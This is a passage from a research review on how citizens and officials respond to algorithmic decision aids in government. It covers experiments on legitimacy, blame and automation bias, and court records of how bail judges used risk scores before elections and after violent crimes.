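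Waldman and Martin varied how the organisation supervised the program. The average legitimacy score was −26.39 when the organisation did nothing, −3.86 when it notified citizens that a program made the decision, and 8.94 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Decisions made entirely by humans averaged −8.72, so people preferred a supervised program to human officials. However, the human average would have been higher without the decisions that relied on data about people's web browsing, which participants particularly disliked when humans used it.

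Oversight mattered most when the stakes were high. It added about 19 points over notification alone for parole and 17 for policing, but only 2 for potholes.

Longoni and colleagues found a similar effect. In one study, 304 people read that Michigan had miscalculated most of its disability benefits. Those who had read about a failed algorithm expected another algorithm in Ohio to fail too (5.39 out of 7). The rating dropped to 4.30, about the same as for a person working alone, when the Ohio algorithm made only an initial calculation and a person made the final decision.

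Since most of the systems in this debate are decision aids, people may generalise less from one system's failure to other systems than the main results suggest. But no one in the study read about a failure that happened despite human oversight. A family wrongly accused of fraud by a system that officials were supposed to be checking might be less reassured by the promise that an official will be involved in the next one.

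Participants saw decisions as more legitimate when a professional oversaw them, without any sign that the oversight worked. In Waldman and Martin's descriptions, the share of wrong decisions was the same with or without a professional, although some participants may have assumed that the professional would correct a few. An agency could therefore gain legitimacy by employing an overseer who approves everything. This would hide automation bias from the public until a case came to light in which the overseer had clearly not checked the decision.

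### The failure-by-success argument

An agency may also come to depend on an algorithm because the algorithm works well. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully monitor or control. They identify three problems when the agent is an AI system:

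- **Assessability:** nobody can tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** the government loses the staff and skills it would need to manage without the system.
- **Contestability:** people have no effective way to challenge a decision.

Together, these three problems could produce what Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". In this scenario, AI makes services faster and cheaper, so trust rises and the government gives AI more work. Human expertise then disappears. By the time the problems become more visible, it is hard to go back, and people feel they have lost control of the government's decisions.

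Wuttke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three descriptions, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. In the human version of the tax description, officials checked returns by hand, which was tedious and slow and led to mistakes. In the favourable AI version, a system checked each return in seconds, refunds arrived sooner and costs fell. The other three versions repeated these benefits, and each added a paragraph about one of the problems.

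For dependency, participants read that the tax authority had laid off many of its auditors, and that when the AI made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, the remaining staff lacked the expertise to find out why. For contestability, they read that overworked officials approved most of the AI's decisions without review, that the AI also handled the first round of objections, and that taxpayers had to sue to get a human review. For assessability, they read that the manufacturer refused to disclose the rules and that critics suspected the system of favouring the wealthy.

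The table gives the average answers across tax, welfare and bail, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, with benefits and dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits and poor contestability | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits and poor assessability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

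The favourable description raised trust by half a point, though the comparison favoured AI because the alternative was a slow and error-prone office. More surprisingly, people still felt less in control. When the description also included a problem, trust was about one point lower than when it gave only benefits. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

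Adding the paragraph on dependency lowered trust by between 0.9 and 1 point in all three cases. In the welfare case, however, trust started from a higher level. The human version described waits of four to six weeks that left applicants in hardship, and the favourable AI version raised trust by 0.67 points, compared with about 0.4 for tax and bail. With dependency added, trust in the welfare AI was therefore only 0.24 points below the human version. With poor contestability, it was 0.20 points below. Both differences are too small to rule out chance.

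The bail version of the dependency problem comes closest to the spiral, because it describes automation bias. Participants read that judges increasingly deferred to risk scores without questioning them, and that new judges learned mainly how to interpret the system's output. Compared with people who read about judges working without AI, their trust was 0.57 points lower and their feeling of lost control was 1.2 points higher. In the feedback model, this supports a positive *b*, meaning that greater reliance increases distrust, at least once people find out about it. But participants also read in the same paragraph that the system's decisions might be flawed or biased, so they may have been reacting to the prospect of bad decisions and not to the deference.

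Failure by success and the spiral of mistrust have much the same result. The agency relies heavily on its system, cannot correct the errors and has lost the public's confidence. In failure by success, reliance grows because the system does well and the agency becomes complacent, while in the spiral of mistrust it grows because officials fear blame. Heavy reliance and low trust in an agency could therefore come from either process. The order of events would help distinguish them, because in failure by success reliance should grow while trust is still high, as it did at HMRC.

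The experiment does not test that order, because Wuttke and colleagues compared different descriptions at a single moment, and no participant lived through years of good service before the problems appeared. The trust questions were also about government in general. Participants had just imagined a country that fit the description, so their answers are better evidence of how they would judge such a government than of any change in their trust in the real one.

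### Blaming the judge

The public contributes to the spiral through blame as well as trust. Link 3 also requires officials to expect that following an algorithm will protect their reputations. That expectation would be easiest to understand if citizens did blame officials less when they had followed an algorithm. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether citizens do.

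Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others the judge had advice from an algorithm, from an experienced probation officer or from both. In those versions, the judge had either followed advice to grant probation or gone against advice to imprison the defendant. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

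Ozer and colleagues predicted that people would blame a judge less for following the algorithm and more for ignoring it. Their first study combined samples of 923 and 1,842 Americans. Participants blamed the judge more in both cases than when the judge decided alone. The increase was roughly 0.8 points on the original scale (about 9% of the scale) when the judge agreed with the algorithm and roughly 0.5 points (about 6%) when the judge disagreed.

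Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect, so the blame did not come from a special suspicion of machines.

The increases were small and did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. They also did not appear clearly in the second study, in which 1,423 people read one of three versions where the judge decided alone, agreed with the algorithm or disagreed with it. Average blame did not differ significantly between the versions. Neither study found the protection expected under the theory of reputational cover, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that following an algorithm brings a judge more blame.

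This undermines part of the earlier worked example, in which a recommendation to release cut the blame on the judge by 40%. If the judge fears only public blame, and the recommendation does not reduce it, the judge would detain the defendant with the 0.30 risk whether or not the algorithm recommends release.

### Trust in experts

In the second study, blame varied with participants' trust in experts, which the averages don't show. Ozer and colleagues asked participants how much they distrusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge had ignored the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. When the judge had followed it, they assigned about 17% less, though this difference was not statistically reliable. Trust in experts made almost no difference when the judge had decided alone.

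Only a minority of participants, those near the top of the trust scale, blamed the judge more for ignoring the algorithm than for deciding alone. The others seem to have thought it reasonable for a judge to reject expert advice, even though the advice had turned out to be right.

This is hard to reconcile with the spiral of mistrust. If a scandal makes the public more suspicious of experts and their tools, the additional blame for overriding an algorithm, which McLaughlin and Spiess call Δ, should shrink. Officials would then have more freedom to depart from the algorithm, when the spiral requires them to stick to it.

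This argument is uncertain for two reasons. Participants' levels of trust predated the experiment, so people who trust experts may differ from others in ways that also affect blame. A benefits scandal may also lower trust in the government without changing trust in scientists or doctors. Nobody in the experiment read about a scandal first, so it is a guess that a public that has lost trust would assign blame as the less trusting participants did.

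Ozer and colleagues also looked at why following the algorithm's advice had not protected the judge from blame. They found some support for the idea that people saw the judge as abdicating responsibility. Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who thought so assigned more blame. In their comments, participants often stressed that judges should exercise their own judgment, since "they hold the office". The data did not support another explanation, that people expect better decisions from a judge who has an algorithm's help and are therefore more disappointed by a bad one.

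In the statistical analysis, this feeling accounted for about 66% of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm. That percentage means little, because the effect was too small in this study to distinguish from zero. Ozer and colleagues warn that the result is not very robust.

Still, the idea fits with what people thought of oversight. Citizens like having a human involved because they expect that person to use judgment. An overseer who approves everything may reassure them for years and then, when something goes wrong, take the blame for not having used it.

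### From imagined failures to real ones

All of these experiments used brief written accounts, and most participants had nothing at stake. Longoni and colleagues paid many of their participants 35 cents. Waldman and Martin's participants read 30 descriptions in about ten minutes. People answered immediately after reading, so the experiments did not measure how long a loss of trust lasts.

The accounts also left no doubt about what had happened. Participants read that most of the calculations "were wrong" or that 30% of patients had wrongly been denied care. A real dispute may begin with a claimant alleging a mistake and an agency denying it. Longoni and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently when it is unclear whether there was an error. Some would side with the agency, and others might be angrier about the denial than about the mistake. Apologies, compensation and repairs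 could change their minds again, but no participant in these experiments read about an agency that, like HMRC, had restored its checks.

In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the judge's only kind of mistake was releasing somebody dangerous. In benefits, where the harsh mistake is the visible one, citizens might be less forgiving of an officer who cut a family's payments against an algorithm's correct recommendation.

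There are two more reasons for caution about that experiment. The versions with advice were worded differently from the version without it, and Ozer and colleagues say such differences could affect the results. In the second study, the researchers excluded the 60% of participants who failed the attention check, and those who remained presumably read the story more carefully than most people read the news.

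Link 2 has the weakest support, because none of these experiments lowered people's trust and then measured whom they blamed. A fairly simple experiment could do this by having half of the participants read about a failed benefits system, and the other half about something unrelated, before they all read the story about the judge. Measuring trust before and after a real failure would be harder, because researchers would need to be surveying the right people before anyone knew the system would fail.

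### Why officials might expect cover anyway

Officials might still believe that following an algorithm will protect them, and the theory of reputational cover requires only that they believe it. Many scholars believed it. Ozer and colleagues designed their scenario around a concern common among ethicists and legal scholars, and later found that the legal scholar Harry Surden had described an almost identical case. In Surden's case, a judge overrides a high risk score, the defendant commits a crime, and critics can find the score in the record. Officials could easily find this story persuasive too.

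Officials also answer to people other than the public, such as the colleagues and superiors whom the German managers worried about. A supervisor may only want to know whether an officer followed the procedure, and an officer who did has a good defence even if the public would not accept it. Home Office staff must also explain why they reject a recommendation, and someone can later criticise that explanation.

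Legal liability is another possible reason. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he was wrong. A court would consider whether he had been negligent, which is a different question from the one the survey participants answered.

The average citizen may also react differently from the critics officials actually face. People who trusted experts highly assigned more blame for ignoring the algorithm. If such people are more common among senior managers, lawyers and journalists than among citizens generally, officials could be right to expect criticism from them. A judge might also care more about an angry editorial than about survey participants' mild indifference.

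Finally, officials have few chances to discover that they are wrong. Most judges will never release a defendant who goes on to kill someone. A judge who follows the algorithm for ten years and is never attacked in the press may believe that following it protected them, although a judge who ignored it would probably have avoided attack too. Researchers could find out how common this belief is by asking judges to predict how citizens would answer Ozer and colleagues' questions.

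## Experiments on officials: when they follow wrong advice

Officials' beliefs about blame matter for links 3 and 4 only if they change how officials use an algorithm's advice. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong advice, along with evidence against it, and counting how often they still follow the advice. The method comes from aviation psychology, and many of the early participants were students.

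### The flight simulator

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

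Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average results.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

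Students with the aid followed most of its wrong instructions. Only one followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. They did this even though they underrated the aid, estimating afterwards that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid got five more events right overall, because the aid was usually correct. They responded correctly to 94.4% of the events that it handled properly and to 47% of the events that it got wrong or missed. If those rates stayed the same, the share of events *p* that an aid must handle properly for students to do as well with it as without it would be given by

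0.944*p* + 0.470(1 − *p*) = 0.837

so *p* is about 0.77. This is only a rough guide, since students would probably notice a much worse aid and rely on it less.

### Having to justify a decision

The spiral of mistrust depends on officials who expect criticism following the system to protect themselves. Skitka and colleagues tested a mild form of that pressure in 2000. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that participants in simulated flights who had to justify both their strategies and their results followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer events and performed better overall.

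*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a later experiment with a less reliable aid. 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the 60% aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. When the pilots described their decisions, they also tended to "remember" expected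 signals that had never appeared. An official's written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the official checked the automated advice.

These results count against link 3, but the gauges were always right, so the best way for participants to prepare for questions was to check them. A frightened benefits officer may have no equally reliable source to check, and may expect a supervisor to ask about the procedure rather than the claimant.

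The audience seems to matter too. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify themselves to someone with a different view either thought in a more complex way or shifted their position. Officials usually know their audience, so an officer whose manager wants flags upheld can satisfy the manager by upholding them.

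Accountability can also be one-sided. Home Office staff who use IPIC have to explain their decision only when they reject its recommendation, whereas Skitka's participants had to justify their results whether or not they had followed the aid.

The research is also sparse. Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, both with an authority figure present. The experiment with pilots is a third. Wilkins then told 20 of 40 participants in a computer game that they would be interviewed afterwards. This changed how they shared resources with an automated partner, but not how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Nobody in the game had to deal with wrong advice, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

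### The school board experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether automation bias also occurs in government decisions in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants.

The task was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score, despite a good record. Participants played members of a school board who had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm, others that it came from consultants. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

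The score always conflicted with the written evidence. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation and often had the best. The table shows how many participants followed the score and let that teacher go.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

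Most participants chose the teacher with the worst evaluation instead. The differences among citizens were not statistically significant, even when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combined the two groups. The combined results don't rule out a modest effect. If 10.5% of people follow consultants, the share who follow an algorithm could plausibly be between about 8% and 15%.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count following an algorithm's advice as automation bias only if people follow it more readily than a human expert's. This definition is stricter than the usual one, which requires no comparison with a human. The comparison is useful because it separates the effect of the machine from the effect of a number with expert backing.

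It is less clear that the advice was wrong. A board member who believed the scores were 95% accurate had good reason to prefer them to one person's opinion. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people defer to machines more than to experts, but a weaker test of whether they would catch an error.

### The effect of a teacher's name

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. They gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, and 8.6% did when it counted against the teacher with a Dutch surname.

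The evidence for this difference is weak. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.042), but not in the more usual two-sided test (*p* = 0.083). When the researchers left out people who had not read the task properly, the gap was smaller, at 9.5% against 7%, and no longer significant.

The gap between how often people followed the score against El Amrani and against the Dutch teacher was smaller when the advice came from an algorithm. With advice from consultants, 12.9% followed it against El Amrani and 6.2% against the Dutch teacher. With advice from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected a larger gap with the algorithm, since its neutral appearance might make people more comfortable acting on a prejudice. The difference between the two kinds of advice could easily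 be due to chance, but it does not support that expectation.

### Civil servants after a scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed the civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud. They had planned the study before the scandal peaked, but the timing makes it unusually relevant to the spiral, because it measured how officials treated algorithmic advice while the public was angry about an algorithm.

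The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm (about 32 of 662 did) than to follow the consultants (59 of 683). The civil servants also treated El Amrani more favourably than the teacher with a Dutch name. Among those of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the score against El Amrani and 8.3% followed it against the other teacher, the reverse of the pattern among citizens.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and the risks of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how government uses algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between algorithm and consultants was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and not significant. If they are right, public distrust made officials rely less on algorithms, the opposite of link 3, and *a*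 in the feedback model would be negative.

The experiment cannot establish this, because nobody gave the same task to civil servants before the scandal. The only earlier results come from citizens, and both the participants and the surveys differed. The civil servants were about eight years older on average, 71% had higher education compared with about half of the citizens, and fewer than three in ten were women. They all saw the version in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best evaluation, while many citizens saw a milder conflict. The civil servants' survey also had no attention check.

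The comparison with the 498 people who knew less about government algorithms doesn't solve the problem. People who follow the subject may have been sceptical of algorithms long before the scandal. The less informed group also leaned away from the algorithm, and it may have been too small to show a clear difference.

The civil servants may instead have given the answers they thought they should give. The survey was anonymous, but the invitation came from a panel linked to the government, at a time when newspapers were widely covering discrimination by officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this explanation plausible but think real learning is more likely.

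The two explanations have similar implications for the spiral. An official who avoids an algorithm because following it would look bad is acting defensively, but is still relying on it less. The incentive model predicts this behavior when the mistakes that embarrass officials are harsh decisions that came from following a system. The civil servants may have been alert, defensive or both, and none of these would support link 3.

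Still, the civil servants were deciding about an imaginary teacher, and most of them probably had nothing to do with the system behind the scandal. A tax official with a backlog of flagged families and a nervous manager might have behaved differently that same month. A better test of the authors' explanation would be to remind a random half of civil servants about the scandal before the task. So many people were already thinking about the scandal in February 2021 that this test would have worked better a few years later.

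### Police officers and their own judgment

In May 2021, another Dutch experiment tested how officials respond to advice that does or does not match what they already think. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, asked 124 police officers where they would go to help close off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two locations.

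The researchers had interviewed officers to find out which location they would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to use a fast car and head for the motorway. The system recommended either the expected location or the other one, with or without a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
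|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their judgment. The explanations had no statistically significant effect, although a larger study might find a small one for unexpected advice. Selten and colleagues also found that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following it, but this estimate is very uncertain and the true increase could be close to zero.

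This does not show how much the system changed anyone's decision. An officer who already planned to go to the motorway would have "followed" the advice without relying on it. Data from a group of officers who received no recommendation might have helped to answer this, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because the group did not fit their hypotheses. There was also no correct answer, since nobody knew where the imaginary offenders had gone, so officers who rejected unexpected advice may have been correcting an error or ignoring a useful prediction.

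The experiment matters most for link 4. Selten and colleagues note that officers are unlikely to correct a system's errors when they hold the same mistaken beliefs. If a system sends police to the wrong neighbourhood and officers already think that neighbourhood is dangerous, the mistake will go uncorrected even if they don't fear blame. The same habit could also prevent a carefully corrected system from changing a biased officer's mind. Errors can therefore persist, and lead to new disputes, even if link 3 is false.

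Average trust was above the middle of the scale in every group, only a few months after the childcare benefits scandal. This suggests that a scandal about one algorithm need not make officials suspicious of all algorithms, even though citizens tend to generalise. However, there is no earlier measurement to compare these results with, and officials may not associate a system that helps to catch robbers with benefits fraud.

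### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had participants answer before seeing any advice, so the researchers could tell whether the advice had caused a mistake, which neither Dutch team could do. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university.

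Participants had ten seconds or less to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could change their answer after an AI system or a human analyst gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong. In the easier rounds, they had enough information to recognize wrong advice.

The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed the AI's advice in 18.2% of the rounds in which it was wrong and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds.

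The cadets' overall trust in AI was close to the public's, averaging 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but more doubtful that it was more accurate than people. Attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. As in the flight simulator, people's trust in the system was a poor guide to how they used it.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training and teaching about AI may have helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. All the cadets attended an American academy, and most were men.

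The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick with their first answer, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The statistical adjustment should remove part of this problem, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

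If skill does explain some of the gap, it fits McLaughlin and Spiess's prediction about less experienced staff, such as HMRC's temporary workers.

Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure is probably too high, because Kahn and colleagues counted correct advice as rejected when a participant did not switch to it. Their analysis includes 1,592 easier rounds for the public, about as many as the roughly 1,580 in which the public would have seen AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer.

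The cadets cared more about how well the source of the advice had been tested than about whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The rates for AI and human advice were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. A public scandal is a strong sign that a system is unreliable, so officials who think like these cadets should rely on it less afterwards.

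### Workload, habit and fear of blame

The experiments produced very different rates of following bad advice. They measured it in different ways, so the comparison below is only approximate.

| Participants | Number of decisions | Evidence against the advice | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator | 100 | Gauges and a map, checked while steering | 65% |
| Public, identifying aircraft | 10 | Aircraft shapes, seen for ten seconds or less | 18% |
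| West Point cadets, identifying aircraft | 10 | Aircraft shapes, seen for ten seconds or less | 8% |
| Dutch citizens, choosing a teacher | 1 | Written evaluation beside the score | 11% |
| Dutch civil servants, choosing a teacher | 1 | Written evaluation beside the score | 5% |

People followed wrong advice most often where they were busiest. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, concludes that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Participants in the school board experiments had no other tasks, and all of the evidence fitted into one small table.

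People can follow wrong advice in two ways. They may see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look for it. The school board task in the Dutch experiment could detect only the first mistake, because the evidence was impossible to miss. An officer with a pile of suspended Child Benefit claims is more likely to make the second, by not opening the payroll record, and might still do very well on the Dutch task.

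A task with a single decision also gives officials no time to form habits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well, and Selten and colleagues call for research on the same question. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A good system could therefore leave officials badly prepared for its rare mistakes, which would resemble failure by success more than the spiral.

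The systems in these experiments also gave only a score, a label, a location or an instruction, sometimes with a sentence of explanation. An assistant based on a language model can write several paragraphs of reasons, which an official can copy into the case file. Clearly bad reasons could make an error easier to notice. But the official could also have more reputational cover, because the file would contain a detailed justification that took no effort to write. The police officers' indifference to a one-sentence explanation gives little indication of which effect would be larger.

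Organisations can also make people follow advice that they would reject in an experiment. Selten and colleagues cite research on two similar predictive policing systems, in which German officers could depart from the recommendations less easily than Dutch officers. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's standard procedure requires soldiers to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the commanders who wrote the procedure are at fault, and better training for individual soldiers may not help.

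The most important thing missing from these experiments is fear of blame, which link 3 depends on. The cadets earned a little course credit for taking part, and the Dutch civil servants answered anonymously. The accountability experiments came closer because participants had to explain themselves to a researcher, but that is much less frightening than a disciplinary hearing.

An experiment could create more realistic pressure without threatening anyone's job. Researchers could give benefits officers old cases with known errors. They could tell a third of the officers that their manager would review every decision, another third that the manager would review only overrides, and the rest that there would be no review. If the flight simulator results apply to government, officers who expect a review of every decision should catch the most errors. If the theory behind the spiral is right, those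 who expect a review only of overrides should catch the fewest.

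## Court records: what judges do with risk scores under public scrutiny

American bail judges work under pressure that these experiments lack. They decide within minutes whether an arrested person will await trial at home or in jail, and many must win elections to keep their jobs. Courts record both the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's decision, so researchers can check whether judges follow the recommendation more closely when they could lose their seats over a mistake.

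A pretrial risk score adds up points for facts such as past convictions and missed court dates to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Designers or legislators choose a cut-off, and the system recommends release for scores below it and, in some places, detention for scores above it.

The scores are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who would get into trouble and one who would not, the tools would rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who always follows the tools' advice will therefore often follow wrong advice.

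### Judges before an election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) is the closest test of link 3. It covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in competitive partisan elections in 2017. The table gives averages for the whole period.

| | Judges facing re-election | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
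| Judges | 17 | 38 |
| Hearings | 9,513 | 29,440 |
| Cases with a recommendation to detain | 20% | 20% |
| Released despite a recommendation to detain | 68% | 67% |
| Released after a recommendation to release | 89% | 88% |
| Recommendations overridden | 23% | 23% |

Judges released two-thirds of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, so they did not treat its advice as binding. The two groups of judges heard very similar cases. In each group, defendants had about 9.8 prior arrests on average, and 43% faced a felony charge.

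Crime or policing might have changed around the time of the election, so Angelova and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison. This takes the change in the 17 judges' decisions from before to after the election and subtracts the change among judges who were not up for re-election. In an invented example, suppose the release rate for high-risk defendants falls from 70% to 60% among the 17 judges as the election approaches, and from 70% to 67% among the others. The estimated effect of the election is then a drop of 7 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without an election.

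Just before the election, the judges who faced it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. If the judges had come to trust the algorithm over their own judgment, they would probably have kept following it after they won. The quick reversal suggests that they were responding to the election itself.

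This is the opposite of what the Dutch civil servants did after the childcare benefits scandal, and it is the best evidence so far that officials follow an algorithm more when they are under pressure. But it comes from only 17 judges and one election year, so a few unusual judges could have affected the result.

### More reliance, or less leniency?

These judges may have been relying on the algorithm for protection, or they may just have been afraid to release anyone, like the judge in the earlier worked example.

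Low-risk defendants can help separate the two motives. A judge who wanted the algorithm's protection would still release them, because the algorithm recommends it, while a judge who feared every release would detain more of them. But most low-risk defendants have easy cases and would be released even in an election year, so a small change in how many are detained would not settle the question.

Comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off is a better test, because they are almost equally risky but get opposite recommendations. If judges rely more on the algorithm before an election, the gap between the two groups' release rates should widen. If judges are only becoming harsher, both rates should fall and the gap should stay about the same.

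Angelova and colleagues also found little change in pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). They conclude that public scrutiny, at least in the form of competitive elections, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

The misconduct result does not show that judges detained the wrong people, because even well-chosen detentions would have had little effect on the total. Suppose the election led judges to detain an additional 10% of the defendants with a recommendation to detain, who made up a fifth of all cases. If three in ten of these people would otherwise have missed court or faced a new arrest, total misconduct would fall by

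0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to detect. Seven in ten of the additional people in jail would have caused no trouble, and nobody could have identified them afterwards.

### Judges after a violent crime

In a separate study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined a different kind of pressure, using records from a large mid-Atlantic US city. They identified each judge's first case in which police had arrested someone for homicide or another violent first-degree felony while that person was free awaiting trial. The judge had usually not released that person, and the crime gave the judge little useful information about the next, unrelated defendant.

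Over the judge's next four shifts, the release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. It came mainly from low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Judges became 5.2 points more likely to override this advice, which they normally did in about 12% of cases.

A violent crime made judges follow the algorithm less and an election made them follow it more, but both made them harsher. Before the election, the harsher choice was often what the algorithm recommended, while after the crime it meant going against the algorithm. Under scrutiny, judges seem to favour the decision least likely to cause a visible failure, which in bail cases is detention.

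Fear of blame may not explain the reaction to violent crimes. Angelova and colleagues think judges, like people generally, overestimate a risk when they can easily recall a recent example. Albright suggests the result also fits the incentive model, because a prominent crime could increase scrutiny of lenient judges. The study does not measure press coverage or complaints, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

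The change also varied among defendants. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants but by only 0.7 points for white defendants, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Defendants on probation or parole also fared worse than others. This resembles selective adherence, because judges kept following the algorithm's lenient advice for some groups but rejected it more often for others. Most of this difference would not show in a judge's overall rate of agreement with the algorithm.

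The additional detentions did not clearly improve safety. Misconduct among the defendants judges released fell by 0.1 points, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true change could have been several points in either direction.

### Scrutiny of judges and distrust of algorithms

An election puts the judge's reputation at risk, not the algorithm's. A challenger can attack a judge for releasing someone who then committed a crime, even if few voters know the court uses risk scores. In the spiral of mistrust, people have already seen the algorithm make mistakes, so following it should protect a judge less. The election finding may therefore overstate how much officials would rely on an algorithm after a scandal about it.

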